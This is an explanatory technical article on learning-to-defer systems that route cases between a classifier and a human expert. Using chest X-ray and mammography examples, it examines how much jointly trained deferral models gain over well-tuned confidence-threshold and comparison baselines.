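# How much do jointly trained deferral models gain over well-tuned confidence thresholds?

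## What is a deferral model, and what is it compared with?

A deferral model is a machine-learning system that answers some cases itself and passes the rest to a human. Research on these models is called "learning to defer", and its usual examples come from work where mistakes can have serious consequences and human attention is scarce, such as medical imaging and content moderation. In many papers, researchers train the part that predicts and the part that defers together, then report that the human-machine team makes fewer mistakes than a team run by a simple rule, such as "ask the human whenever the model is unsure". The size of the reported gain depends on how well the researchers set up the simple rule.

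Chest X-rays are the running example here. In *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023), either a model or a radiologist decides whether each X-ray shows pneumonia. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) discusses existing software that works similarly. It reports some X-rays as normal without a human reading them and leaves the rest to radiologists. One such product, from Oxipit, has a European CE mark for this use. UK law still requires a human to sign every report, although the country has a 30% shortfall of radiologists. At settings that catch more than 99% of abnormal X-rays, such software has cleared only 28% to 67% of normal ones, so radiologists would still read at least a third of the normal X-rays.

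### The parts and the measurements

The *classifier* is the model that predicts a label ("pneumonia" or "no pneumonia") for cases that are not deferred. The *expert*, who receives the deferred cases, is a radiologist here, but in many experiments is a simulated human or a second model. The *deferral rule*, also called a rejector, is the function that assigns each case to the classifier or the expert.

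"Correct" means agreement with a reference label, which may also come from people. In the X-ray case, as Mozannar and colleagues point out, the label could be the consensus of three or more radiologists, while the expert is a single radiologist who had no part in the consensus. The expert may also have information that the classifier lacks, such as the patient's medical records. To fit a deferral rule, researchers therefore need the film, the reference label and the expert's own answer for each training case, and the expert's answer is often the most expensive to obtain.

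*System accuracy* is the share of all cases that the team gets right, whoever answers. The *deferral rate* is the share of cases that go to the expert, and *coverage* is one minus that rate. One system may look more accurate than another only because it defers more cases, so researchers often plot accuracy against deferral rate. They rank the cases by a score for how much each seems worth deferring, send the top 1% to the expert, then the top 2%, and so on, and record the team's accuracy at each step. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, sorted their test X-rays this way to compare methods at equal coverage.

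The left end of the curve, where nothing is deferred, is the classifier's accuracy, and the right end, where everything is deferred, is the expert's. Deferring at random gives a straight line between them. The higher of the two ends is the *floor*. Always deferring or never deferring is enough to reach it, so something is wrong with a tuned rule that scores below it.

### The best possible rule

Write x for the film, y for the correct label, h(x) for the classifier's label and m for the expert's answer. Let r(x) be 1 when the rule defers and 0 when it does not. The system error, which is one minus system accuracy, is then

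error(h, r) = P(r(x) = 0 and h(x) ≠ y) + P(r(x) = 1 and m ≠ y).

The system's error counts the classifier's mistakes on the films it keeps and the expert's mistakes on the rest. Mozannar and Sontag derived the classifier and deferral rule that minimise this error. Because the error is an average over films, and the choice for one film does not restrict the choice for another, it is enough to minimise the chance of a mistake on each film separately.

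Fix one film x. If the classifier answers with label k, the chance of a mistake is 1 − P(y = k | x), which is smallest for the most probable label. If the expert answers, the chance of a mistake is 1 − P(expert correct | x). The best policy takes the smaller of the two:

- when predicting, give the label k with the largest P(y = k | x);
- defer when that largest probability is at most P(expert correct | x).

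Suppose the true probability of pneumonia given a film is 30%. The best prediction is "no pneumonia", which is right 70% of the time. If the radiologist is right on 85% of films that look like this one, deferring cuts the chance of a mistake from 30% to 15%. Deferring is better here even if the radiologist is less accurate than the model overall. What the radiologist knows beyond the film doesn't need separate treatment, because P(expert correct | x) already averages over it. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, note that this extra knowledge means an expert can beat even the best classifier that sees only x.

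So the decision for each film depends on two numbers. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) shows that two are still enough with several experts: the largest label probability and the best available expert's chance of being right.

In practice the classifier is often fixed and imperfect, and consulting the expert takes time that has to be accounted for. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the best rule for that situation, with a second model as the expert: defer when P(expert correct | x) − P(classifier correct | x) is larger than a deferral cost c. Raising c lowers the deferral rate, so varying c traces out the whole curve. They also showed that the loss from a wrong decision equals the gap between the two sides of this inequality. If c is 0 and, on some type of film, the classifier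 is right 80% of the time and the radiologist 82%, choosing the wrong one loses two points of accuracy on those films and nothing elsewhere. A rule built on rough estimates can therefore come quite close to the optimum, provided that it decides correctly where the gap is large.

The formula assumes that the expert's accuracy on a given film is fixed, but real radiologists tire. Mou and colleagues cite a mammography study of 197 radiologists in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Deferral may add to the fatigue. Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists who no longer see the easy normal films will face a denser, more tiring list. Mou and colleagues account for changes in accuracy by letting the expert's probability of being correct depend on time as well as on the film, which leaves the rule's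 basic comparison unchanged.

### Two simple rules

The optimal rule can be implemented almost directly with two models. One is an ordinary classifier, whose confidence is the probability it gives its top label. The other predicts whether the expert will be right. The *comparison rule* defers when the expert's predicted chance of being right is higher than the classifier's confidence. In the deferral literature, it goes back to *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019), which ranked cases by estimated human error minus estimated algorithm error and gave the algorithm those where the difference was largest. In a test on retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease, doctors alone had an error rate of about 5.5% and the algorithm alone about 4%. Dividing the cases well between them lowered it to roughly 3.5%. Part of the drop from 4% to 3.5% came from using the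 doctors' freed time for second opinions on the remaining cases, so it does not measure routing alone.

The comparison rule, which Mozannar and colleagues call a "natural baseline", is optimal when the probability estimates are perfect, so joint training cannot beat it in that case. Joint training can only do better if the classifier is too limited to find the most probable label everywhere, there is too little data, or the probability estimates are off. Calibration (making stated confidence match observed accuracy) and tuning an offset between the two numbers the rule compares can partly fix inaccurate estimates without changing the classifier.

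The other common baseline, an *own-confidence threshold*, is cruder because it defers whenever the classifier's confidence falls below a fixed value, whoever the expert is. In effect, it treats P(expert correct | x) as a constant. This is harmless if the radiologist is equally accurate on every film, but can lead to poor deferral decisions otherwise.

### Joint and staged training

Both simple rules belong to *staged training*. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, wrote the procedure as two minimisations, one after the other:

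1. choose h to minimise P(h(x) ≠ y), ignoring the expert;
2. keep that h and choose r to minimise error(h, r).

*Joint training* chooses h and r together to minimise error(h, r). Gradient descent can't directly minimise a count of mistakes, so joint methods use a smoother substitute called a surrogate loss. Other papers use different names for joint and staged training. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) calls them "single-stage" and "two-stage", and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) uses "post-hoc" for a deferral rule learned on top of a fixed model.

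In theory, joint training can do no worse than staged training, because the staged solution is one of the pairs it can choose, but its advantage may be small. The best classifier in the derivation above always gives the most probable label and does not depend on the expert, so staged training loses nothing if it finds that classifier. Consistent with this, Charusaie and colleagues found that the worst-case gap between the two approaches shrinks as the family of available classifiers grows richer.

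Staged training is also practical when a hospital cannot retrain a large or proprietary model, which is why Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) kept theirs fixed in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*. In their results, a deferral rule did not always help. On 324 chest X-rays with real radiologists' readings, the AI alone was right on 92.0% of labels, the radiologists on 91.9%, and the best ordinary staged rule on 92.0%, the same as the floor. The dataset is small, and Sun and colleagues had to pool the readings of up to ten radiologists into one, which obscures the individual strengths a deferral rule could use. On two larger X-ray collections, staged deferral beat the floor by 4.0 and 1.3 points, but the AI's answers there were simulated, with an error rate set for each disease.

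### An example with three groups

This example uses invented numbers to show how the rules differ. Suppose the films fall into three equal groups: routine films, films that are hard to read without the patient's history, and blurred films.

| Group | Classifier correct | Radiologist correct |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 95% | 90% |
| History needed | 70% | 90% |
| Blurred | 60% | 50% |
| All films | 75.0% | 76.7% |

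If the classifier's confidence is perfectly calibrated (95%, 70% and 60% on the three groups) and the comparison rule uses the radiologist's true accuracy on each group, system accuracy depends on the deferral rate as follows.

| Deferral rate | Own-confidence threshold | Comparison rule | Random deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| One third | 71.7% | 81.7% | 75.6% |
| Two thirds | 78.3% | 80.0% | 76.1% |
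| All | 76.7% | 76.7% | 76.7% |

The own-confidence threshold sends the blurred films first, because the classifier is least sure of them. The radiologist does even worse on those films, so accuracy drops to 71.7%, below what random deferral would give. Accuracy recovers only when the threshold also sends the films that need a history, and the best result is (95 + 90 + 50) / 3 = 78.3%. Jitkrittum and colleagues described this failure for specialist experts, which are good on one part of the data and poor on the rest. Better calibration would not help, because the classifier's confidence is already perfectly calibrated.

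The comparison rule sends the radiologist only the films that need a history, and it scores (95 + 90 + 60) / 3 = 81.7%. It also uses half as much of the radiologist's time as the best threshold.

Joint training can change the classifier itself. Under staged training, the classifier uses part of its limited capacity on films that need a history, although the radiologist will answer those anyway. A jointly trained classifier can do badly on those films without lowering the system's accuracy, so it can use that capacity on other films. If this raises its accuracy on the blurred films to 66%, the system scores (95 + 90 + 66) / 3 = 83.7%. This is consistent with the optimality of the comparison rule, because the original 60% reflected the classifier's limits rather than the best prediction possible from those films.

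A paper that tested its joint model only against the own-confidence threshold would report a gain of 5.3 points. Of these, 3.3 come from taking the radiologist's strengths into account, which the comparison rule does without any joint training, and 2.0 come from the reshaped classifier. The share of the advantage that disappears against the better baseline is

(strong baseline − weak baseline) / (joint model − weak baseline) = (81.7 − 78.3) / (83.7 − 78.3),

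which is 62.5% when computed from the unrounded accuracies. This share is the quantity to estimate from the published experiments.

The share needs careful interpretation because it depends on the choice of weak baseline. If the weak baseline can defer at most a third of the films, its accuracy is 71.7% and the share rises to 83.3%, even though the classifier, radiologist and joint model are the same. When the joint model barely beats the weak baseline, the denominator is close to zero, so a few test cases can change the share greatly. The share exceeds 100% whenever the strong baseline beats the joint model.

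## How is a strong confidence baseline built?

In the example with three groups of films, the comparison rule reached 81.7% because it used the true accuracy of both the classifier and the radiologist on each group. In a real experiment, researchers have to estimate both, and careless estimates can erase most of the rule's advantage. To build a strong baseline, they train the classifier for ordinary accuracy, choose a confidence score and calibrate it. They then fit a second model that predicts whether the expert will be right, compare its prediction with the classifier's confidence, and tune an offset between the two. Calibration and tuning need validation data, which are films kept out of both the classifier's training set and the final test set.

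### The classifier and its confidence score

Researchers usually train the classifier by minimising log loss, the average of −log(probability given to the correct label). With unlimited data, log loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) used this property in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* to argue that separately trained models approach the optimal deferral rule as the data grow.

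With limited data, the probabilities can be far off even when the labels are good. A network produces one number z_k for each label k, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The largest of these is the usual confidence score. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that this score tends to be too high in modern networks. Once a network labels nearly all its training cases correctly, it can lower the log loss further only by becoming more confident. In one run on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on them got worse. Training for accuracy can therefore distort the probabilities that the comparison rule needs.

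Researchers can also average the probabilities of several networks trained from different starting points (an ensemble), which often gives a better confidence score. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) studied why confidence thresholds fall short of a perfect ordering, which would accept every correct answer before any wrong one. They traced the shortfall to noisy labels, a limited classifier, poor ranking of cases, sampling noise and changes in the data. Rescaling the confidence barely improved the ranking, but ensembles and scores that use richer features of the input did improve it. Ensembles are often more accurate as well, so a fair test would also use one for the joint model.

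### Calibrating the score

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

confidence = max_k exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Setting T above 1 lowers the classifier's confidence, and setting it below 1 raises it. The most probable label stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. With two labels, T = 1.7 turns a confidence of 95% into 85% and one of 55% into 53%.

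Researchers choose the temperature T that gives the lowest log loss on validation data. This is an easy one-dimensional problem, and Mattei and Loureiro (2026) note in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that the Python library scikit-learn now includes the method. They also warn that if the classifier makes no mistakes on a small validation set, the best-fitting T shrinks towards zero, which makes an overconfident classifier even more overconfident. Requiring T to be at least 1 prevents this.

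Isotonic regression can correct distortions that no single temperature fits, but it needs more data. It replaces each stated confidence with the value of a step function that never decreases, chosen to minimise the squared distance from the outcomes (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). If answers for films with a stated confidence of 80% are right more often than those with 85%, the function gives both groups their pooled accuracy.

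Guo and colleagues compared isotonic regression and temperature scaling by expected calibration error. They sorted predictions into 15 bins by confidence and averaged the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins, weighting each bin by its number of cases. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, the error was 16.5% before calibration, 5.0% after isotonic regression and 1.3% after temperature scaling. Temperature scaling had the lower error in 16 of their 19 combinations of dataset and network. Isotonic regression did better on both versions of a film-review task, one of which had only two labels, so both methods are worth trying on a two-label problem such as detecting pneumonia. Guo and colleagues applied isotonic regression to each label separately, which sometimes changed the predicted label and lowered accuracy. Applying it only to the confidence in the top label avoids that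 problem.

### When calibration matters

A threshold on a model's own confidence depends only on how that confidence ranks the cases. Rescaling the confidence without changing the ranking leaves the curve of accuracy against deferral rate unchanged, because each threshold on the old scale has a matching one on the new scale that defers the same cases. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) confirmed this for a language model that states a single confidence s. Temperature scaling maps a higher s to a higher value, so it left the ranking and the curve unchanged.

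With three or more labels, temperature scaling can change how cases rank by confidence, although it never changes the order of labels within a case. Suppose a classifier gives one film the probabilities 52%, 47% and 1%, and another film 60%, 20% and 20%. The second film has the higher confidence. At temperature T = 2, the top probabilities become 47.9% and 46.4%, so the first film now has the higher confidence. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) points out that a researcher can therefore make a softmax threshold look better or worse in published comparisons by changing the scale of the logits, which does not affect accuracy.

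A strong baseline that uses the model's own confidence needs a tuned temperature, T, when there are more than two labels. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) recommends tuning T on the metric the experiment will report, such as the area under the curve of error against coverage, rather than on log loss. The T that ranks cases best may not give accurate probabilities, but researchers can correct them afterwards with isotonic regression.

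The comparison rule depends on the confidence values themselves, because it compares the classifier's confidence with the radiologist's accuracy. Suppose the classifier reports 95% confidence on some films but is right on only 85% of them, while the radiologist is right on 90%. Without calibration, the rule compares 95 with 90 and leaves these films to the classifier. After calibration, it compares 85 with 90 and defers to the radiologist, which raises accuracy on those films by five percentage points. Calibration would not change the order in which the own-confidence threshold ranks the films.

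A constant offset can replace calibration if the classifier is overconfident by the same amount everywhere, but usually it isn't. Take two equally common types of film and the temperature of 1.7 from above:

| Film type | Stated confidence | Classifier correct | Radiologist correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 85% | 90% |
| B | 55% | 53% | 51% |

The best policy defers type A and keeps type B, for a system accuracy of (90 + 53) / 2 = 71.5%. The radiologist's accuracy is below the model's stated confidence by five points on type A and four on type B. Any offset large enough to defer type A therefore also defers type B, so the uncalibrated rule can reach at most (90 + 51) / 2 = 70.5%, one point less than with calibration.

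### Predicting whether the expert is right

The second model is an ordinary binary classifier that takes the film as input and predicts whether the expert's answer matches the reference label. It also needs calibrating, because its output is used in the same comparison. When many experts share the work, Alves and colleagues fit one model for all of them, with the expert's identity as an added input. Each training case then needs an answer from only one expert, whereas many joint methods for several experts require an answer from every expert on every case.

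Alves and colleagues tested this on fraud alerts with nine simulated analysts, each with a limited workload. Their system lowered the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with other methods. Some of that reduction may come from optimising all case assignments together under the workload limits.

In their test on retinal photographs, Raghu and colleagues obtained the two error estimates from two small networks. A separate, large network graded each photograph on a five-point scale, where grade 3 or above means the patient needs a specialist. The small networks took the large network's internal representation of each photograph as input. One predicted whether doctors would disagree about the photograph, as a stand-in for doctors' error, and the other predicted whether the large network would disagree with the doctors. Both targets came from doctors' grades, so they only approximate the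 errors that the rule should compare.

Several doctors had discussed each test photograph and agreed on a reference grade. Dividing these photographs with the comparison rule beat both trivial policies, even though doctors were more accurate than the algorithm on only 5% of them.

Raghu and colleagues also ranked the photographs by the algorithm's own uncertainty, m(1 − m), where m is its probability that the patient needs a specialist. This ranking also beat both trivial policies, but by less than the two predictors did. They then measured how much work the algorithm could safely take over by checking how far down each ranking it went without a mistake. It made no mistakes on the first 35% of photographs when they were ranked by its own uncertainty, and none on the first 44% when they were ranked by the two predictors. On a second collection with noisier labels, ranking by the algorithm's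 own uncertainty did slightly better. In one of three training runs there, the predictors had placed two of the algorithm's mistakes early in the list.

Ranking by the actual difference in error worked much better than ranking by the predicted difference, so inaccurate error estimates were still preventing much of the possible gain. A baseline with a weak second model can therefore be much less accurate than it could be.

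### Tuning the offset

Write ê(x) for the second model's estimate that the expert is right and ĉ(x) for the classifier's calibrated confidence. The tuned comparison rule defers when

ê(x) − ĉ(x) > τ,

where τ is the offset. With perfect estimates and no charge for the expert's time, the best offset is zero. In practice, a nonzero offset can make up for one model being systematically more optimistic than the other.

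To find the best offset, researchers rank the validation cases by ê(x) − ĉ(x), compute system accuracy at each deferral rate, and choose the offset that gives the highest accuracy. This takes a single pass through the ranked cases and no retraining. To compare methods at a fixed deferral rate, they can instead choose the offset that defers the required share of validation cases.

The search always includes both trivial policies. Each estimate lies between 0 and 1, so the difference lies between −1 and 1, and the rule never defers with an offset of 1 and always defers with any offset below −1. The chosen offset does at least as well as every other candidate, so the tuned rule cannot fall below the floor *on the validation data*. The same holds for a rule that uses an own-confidence threshold, since it never defers when the threshold is 0 and always defers when the threshold is above 1.

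This gives a simple test for undertuned baselines. In the example with three groups of films, suppose the classifier is overconfident, with a stated confidence of 99% on routine films, 95% on films that need a history and 90% on blurred films. The true accuracies are unchanged, so the radiologist's 90%, 90% and 50% differ from the stated confidence by −9, −5 and −40 points. With an offset of zero, the rule never defers and scores 75.0%, below the floor of 76.7%. With an offset of −7 points, it defers only the films that need a history and scores 81.7% again.

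If a paper reports that a joint model scored 79.0% against 75.0% for this untuned rule, at least 1.7 points of the 4.0-point gap come from the lack of tuning, because the rule could have scored 76.7% by sending every film to the radiologist. In this example the lack of tuning accounts for the whole gap, since the tuned rule beats the joint model by 2.7 points. A reader can compare a rule with the better of the classifier alone and the expert alone in any paper that gives both accuracies.

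A small shortfall on test data may be due to chance. With 400 test films and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400), or two points. The floor also changes if the expert can take only some of the cases, because always deferring is no longer possible. A rule can also pass the test and still be weak, as the own-confidence threshold did in the original example.

### Predicting who is right

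Researchers can train one model to predict whether the expert or the classifier will be right, instead of estimating two accuracies and subtracting. Clivio, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts*, showed that this reduces to ordinary binary classification. They drop the cases where both are right or both are wrong, because deferring doesn't change the number of errors there. They then label each remaining case 1 if the expert was right and 0 if the classifier was, and fit any standard classifier to the labels.

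The reduction works because the dropped cases cancel out. For a film x, let a be the probability that only the expert is right and b the probability that only the classifier is right. The probability that both are right counts equally towards each one's accuracy, so

P(expert correct | x) − P(classifier correct | x) = a − b.

On the remaining cases, the new model estimates q = a / (a + b), which is above one half exactly when a is larger than b. Deferring when q is above one half is therefore the same as using the comparison rule with an offset of zero, except that the two original models don't need to be on the same scale.

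Clivio and colleagues applied the method to the task of telling which of two variables causes the other. The classifier was a statistical method, and some of the experts were simulated to be stronger in some domains, such as medicine or physics, than in others. Combining the classifier with an expert was more accurate than using either alone or deferring at random.

The method's main drawback is that it can train only on cases where exactly one of the classifier and the expert is right. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, that happens in 18% of cases, so 1,000 films leave 180 for training. Another problem arises when the expert has time for only a few cases. Ranking films by q can then send the wrong ones first, because the gain from deferring, a − b = (a + b)(2q − 1), also depends on how often exactly one of them is right. Suppose only one is right on 2% of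 films of some type, and it is always the expert. Then q is 100%, but deferring gains two points. On another type, only one is right on 40% of films and q is 75%, so deferring gains 20 points, yet ranking by q would send the first type to the expert first.

A related approach keeps every case and predicts the difference directly, with a target of 1 if only the expert is right, −1 if only the classifier is and 0 otherwise. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) compared this with several other staged rules on photographs and medical images, using one network as the classifier and another, usually larger, as the expert. The rules performed similarly on clean data, but their results differed with mislabelled training data, rare categories or a specialist expert. Predicting the difference was among the strongest methods in several of these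 settings, but it failed badly on one set of tissue images with a specialist expert, possibly because it overfitted. A rule that estimated the expert's confidence and compared it with the classifier's was also competitive in places, though usually behind the paper's own new staged method. No single staged rule is safe as the only baseline, and validation data can be used to choose between them.

### CoDoC: tuning a deferral range

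*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) introduces CoDoC, a staged system for diagnostic software that a hospital cannot retrain. CoDoC does not use the image. For each past case, it needs the software's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's opinion and the confirmed diagnosis (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*). A few hundred cases are typically enough.

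For each score the software gives, CoDoC estimates whether the software or the clinician is the better choice. A weight sets how much catching a disease matters relative to clearing a healthy patient. CoDoC usually defers cases with middling scores to the clinician and lets the software decide those with very low or very high scores. It is thus a comparison rule in which the clinician's estimated accuracy depends only on the software's score.

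A plain search for the best range is less reliable when data are scarce, because many ranges can do equally well on the tuning cases but differently on new ones. CoDoC therefore smooths the score distributions before comparing the two sides, using validation data to set the amount of smoothing. Dvijotham and colleagues found that the two methods gave nearly identical results with large tuning sets, but CoDoC did better on a US mammography collection with only 26 cancers available for tuning.

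On UK mammograms from 25,856 women, CoDoC deferred to the country's standard procedure, in which two readers examine each mammogram and a third opinion may settle disagreements:

| UK mammography | Cancers caught | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Standard double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% |

Human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false alarms, although the rounded figures in the table imply about 20%. On the US collection, CoDoC caught 96.7% of cancers, the same share as a single radiologist, and raised the share of healthy women cleared from 84.5% to 90.9%, with about half as many readings. All these results come from simulations on past cases. Dvijotham and colleagues did not compare CoDoC with a jointly trained system, but suggested that joint training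 might bring further gains.

Dvijotham and colleagues also tested five commercial systems that use chest X-rays to decide who needs a laboratory test for tuberculosis, on data from 23,954 people in Bangladesh. CoDoC improved three of the systems, clearing between 1.7 and 5.0 percentage points more of the people without tuberculosis, but it did not improve the two most accurate ones. To see whether better tuning could have helped, they allowed up to ten separate deferral ranges and fitted them to the test data itself. Even with this advantage, the two systems barely improved, so no rule based on their scores alone could have gained much. A second model that looks at the X-ray could still do better if it can tell apart X-rays that have the same score but differ in how well radiologists read them.

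## When is the model's own confidence enough?

In the example with three groups of films, the joint model beat the best own-confidence threshold by 5.3 points. Only 2.0 points came from its reshaped classifier, and the other 3.3 came from accounting for the radiologist's strengths when deferring. To measure the effect of accounting for the expert's strengths in real experiments, researchers keep the classifier fixed and change only the deferral rule.

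If information about the expert barely improves deferral decisions when the classifier is fixed, a confidence threshold is a fair baseline, and a joint model's gain over it comes from the joint model's classifier. If the information helps a lot, beating a threshold is weak evidence for joint training, because the gain may come from the information alone.

### When a threshold defers the same cases

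Write c(x) and e(x) for the true chances that the classifier and the expert are right on film x. The optimal rule for a fixed classifier defers the films with the largest e(x) − c(x) first, while an own-confidence threshold defers those with the smallest c(x) first. Jitkrittum and colleagues proved that the two rules have the same curve of accuracy against deferral rate if, for every pair of films x and x′,

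c(x) ≤ c(x′) exactly when c(x) − e(x) ≤ c(x′) − e(x′).

Ranking films by the classifier's confidence puts them in the right order for deferral if the radiologist is equally accurate on every film, because subtracting the classifier's accuracy from a constant gives the largest gains where the classifier is weakest. The order is also right if the radiologist's accuracy varies, as long as it rises more slowly than the classifier's. Suppose the classifier is right on 60%, 75% and 95% of three types of film, and the radiologist on 80%, 85% and 90%. Deferring gains 20 points on the first type, gains 10 on the second and loses 5 on the third, so the films with the lowest confidence are the best ones to defer. The order is wrong when the radiologist's accuracy falls faster than the classifier's on hard films, as with the blurred films in the original example.

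The proof uses the true chance c(x), so its guarantee doesn't cover a classifier whose stated confidence ranks films badly. Researchers also need some of the expert's answers to set the threshold. If the radiologist is right on 85% of every type of film, the most accurate threshold is 85%, which researchers can't work out from the classifier's output.

Even when the expert's accuracy varies, a second model may not be able to predict it. Its estimate for every film is then close to the expert's average accuracy, and the comparison rule becomes a threshold on the classifier's own confidence again. Jitkrittum and colleagues describe a related case in which the expert is a model that outputs the true label probabilities. The expert's confidence in a film is then the probability of the most likely label. A good classifier already estimates that probability, so a second model adds little.

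### Specialists, noisy labels and shifted data

Jitkrittum and colleagues identified three situations in which a threshold can fail. One is a specialist expert, like the radiologist in the original example.

Label noise can also make a confidence threshold defer the wrong cases. If some cases have random labels, neither the classifier nor the expert can do better than chance on them. The classifier's confidence is low on these cases, so the threshold defers them first and gains nothing. Suppose a fifth of the films have random labels, and on the rest the classifier is right 80% of the time and the radiologist 90%. If the radiologist has time for a fifth of the films, the threshold would send only the randomly labeled ones. Sending the same number of other films instead would raise system accuracy by two points. Deferring noisy cases wastes the expert's time but does not directly lower accuracy,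 so label noise matters less when the expert can take many cases.

The last situation is a shift between training and test data, which can make the classifier's confidence misleading. A classifier that saw few examples of a disease in training may confidently mistake it for a common one, and a threshold would not defer those films.

Jitkrittum and colleagues tested all three cases on photographs, with a small network as the classifier and a larger one as the expert. For the specialist expert, they used ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 categories, 119 of them dog breeds, and trained the expert on all the dog photographs but only part of the rest. For label noise, they gave random labels to the training images in 10 or 25 of CIFAR-100's categories. For the shift, they cut the training images from 500 to 50 per category in half or three quarters of the categories, then tested on equal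 numbers of images from each category.

The learned deferral rules were small networks that took only the classifier's output probabilities as input. They beat the threshold in all three situations, and the gains were clearer when the specialisation or the shift was stronger. On the unmodified datasets, the threshold was about as good. But a learned rule that predicted the difference in correctness overfitted badly when the dog specialist had trained on 8% of the other photographs, even though the rule's two hidden layers had only 64 and 16 units.

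### How large is the gain with a dog specialist?

Soen and colleagues repeated the dog experiment and published the accuracies. The table shows system accuracy when each rule defers 25% of the photographs. The last column is for a rule that predicts the difference in correctness.

| Other photographs kept for training the expert | Expert alone | Random deferral | Threshold | Predicted difference |
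|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70.8% | 68.4% | 70.0% | 70.2% |
| 4% | 43.1% | 61.5% | 63.7% | 66.1% |
| 2% | 34.1% | 59.2% | 62.9% | 65.4% |

With a generalist expert, the predicted difference adds only 0.2 points. With a specialist, it adds about 2.5.

The classifier alone, however, is right on 67.6% of the photographs. With either specialist, both rules are less accurate than that at this deferral rate, and a tuned rule would defer far less. Only about 12% of the photographs show dogs, so a rule that defers 25% of all photographs must send at least 13% to an expert that is poor at classifying them. Much of the 2.5-point gain comes from reducing the errors caused by deferring too often.

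The published accuracies also show roughly what a sensible rule could gain. With the 4% specialist, the classifier is right on 67.1% of the photographs without dogs and the expert on 38.3%. Combined with the overall accuracies, these figures imply that the classifier is right on about 71% of the photographs with dogs and the expert on about 79%. Deferring every photograph with a dog, about 12% of the total, and nothing else would put system accuracy roughly 0.12 × 8 points, or just under one point, above the floor. A rule that also picked the right photographs to defer within each group could gain more.

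### Six settings with small images

Soen and colleagues also compared five approaches on CIFAR-100 and on two medical collections from MedMNIST, a set of small-image benchmarks. PathMNIST contains colon tissue in nine categories, and DermaMNIST contains skin lesions in seven. The classifier stayed fixed throughout. The approaches were:

- an own-confidence threshold, with no further training;
- a two-stage loss, which trains a deferral rule on top of the fixed classifier;
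- an estimator of the difference in correctness between the classifier and the expert;
- an estimator of the expert's confidence, which the rule compares with the classifier's;
- their own density-ratio loss.

The density-ratio loss gives each training case two weights, one that is high when the classifier does well and one that is high when the expert does well. A small network learns to distinguish the two weighted sets of cases, and the system defers cases that look more typical of the expert's successes. In a limiting version, the score is the expert's accuracy minus the classifier's, divided by the sum of the two. With no penalty for deferring, this score gives the same decisions as the optimal rule, but it can rank cases differently. A case where deferring raises the chance of a correct answer from 20% to 30% scores higher than one where it raises the chance from 60% to 75%, although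 the second gains more accuracy.

The table gives system accuracy when half the cases go to the expert. For the density-ratio loss, it shows the version that did better on the PathMNIST specialist.

| Setting | Random | Threshold | Two-stage loss | Difference | Expert's confidence | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, clean | 67.3% | 70.2% | 68.4% | 69.9% | 70.1% | 70.1% |
| PathMNIST, clean | 85.7% | 86.7% | 87.1% | 86.8% | 86.8% | 86.9% |
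| CIFAR-100, noisy labels | 58.5% | 61.3% | 60.1% | 61.2% | 61.4% | 61.3% |
| CIFAR-100, rare categories | 41.9% | 43.9% | 42.9% | 45.6% | 43.9% | 44.9% |
| PathMNIST, specialist | 84.1% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 84.6% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| DermaMNIST, specialist | 74.2% | 73.3% | 73.5% | 76.4% | 75.5% | 76.1% |

On clean data, the confidence threshold is within half a point of the best approach. Noisy labels hurt it only when the expert can take only a few cases. With noisy labels, the best alternative leads by 0.9 points when the expert takes 20% of the cases and by 0.1 points when the expert takes half.

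Different methods do badly in different specialist settings. On DermaMNIST, where the expert specialises in moles and melanoma, the threshold and the two-stage loss do worse than random deferral. On PathMNIST, where the expert specialises in tumour-related tissue, the difference estimator reaches 84.6%, below the classifier's own accuracy of about 85.0%. The two-stage loss may be at a disadvantage because Soen and colleagues trained it for one deferral cost and then moved its threshold, whereas researchers usually retrain it for each cost.

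The threshold's failure on DermaMNIST is much smaller if the system does not have to defer half the cases. Among the deferral rates that Soen and colleagues list, the threshold reaches its highest accuracy, 76.1%, when it defers 15% of cases, and the best alternative reaches 76.6% when it defers 20%. That gap is about ten of the 2,005 test images. Never deferring gives about 76.0%. When each method uses its best listed rate, the threshold is within 0.7 points of the best alternative in five of the six settings. These rates were chosen by their results on the test data, so the smallest differences mean little.

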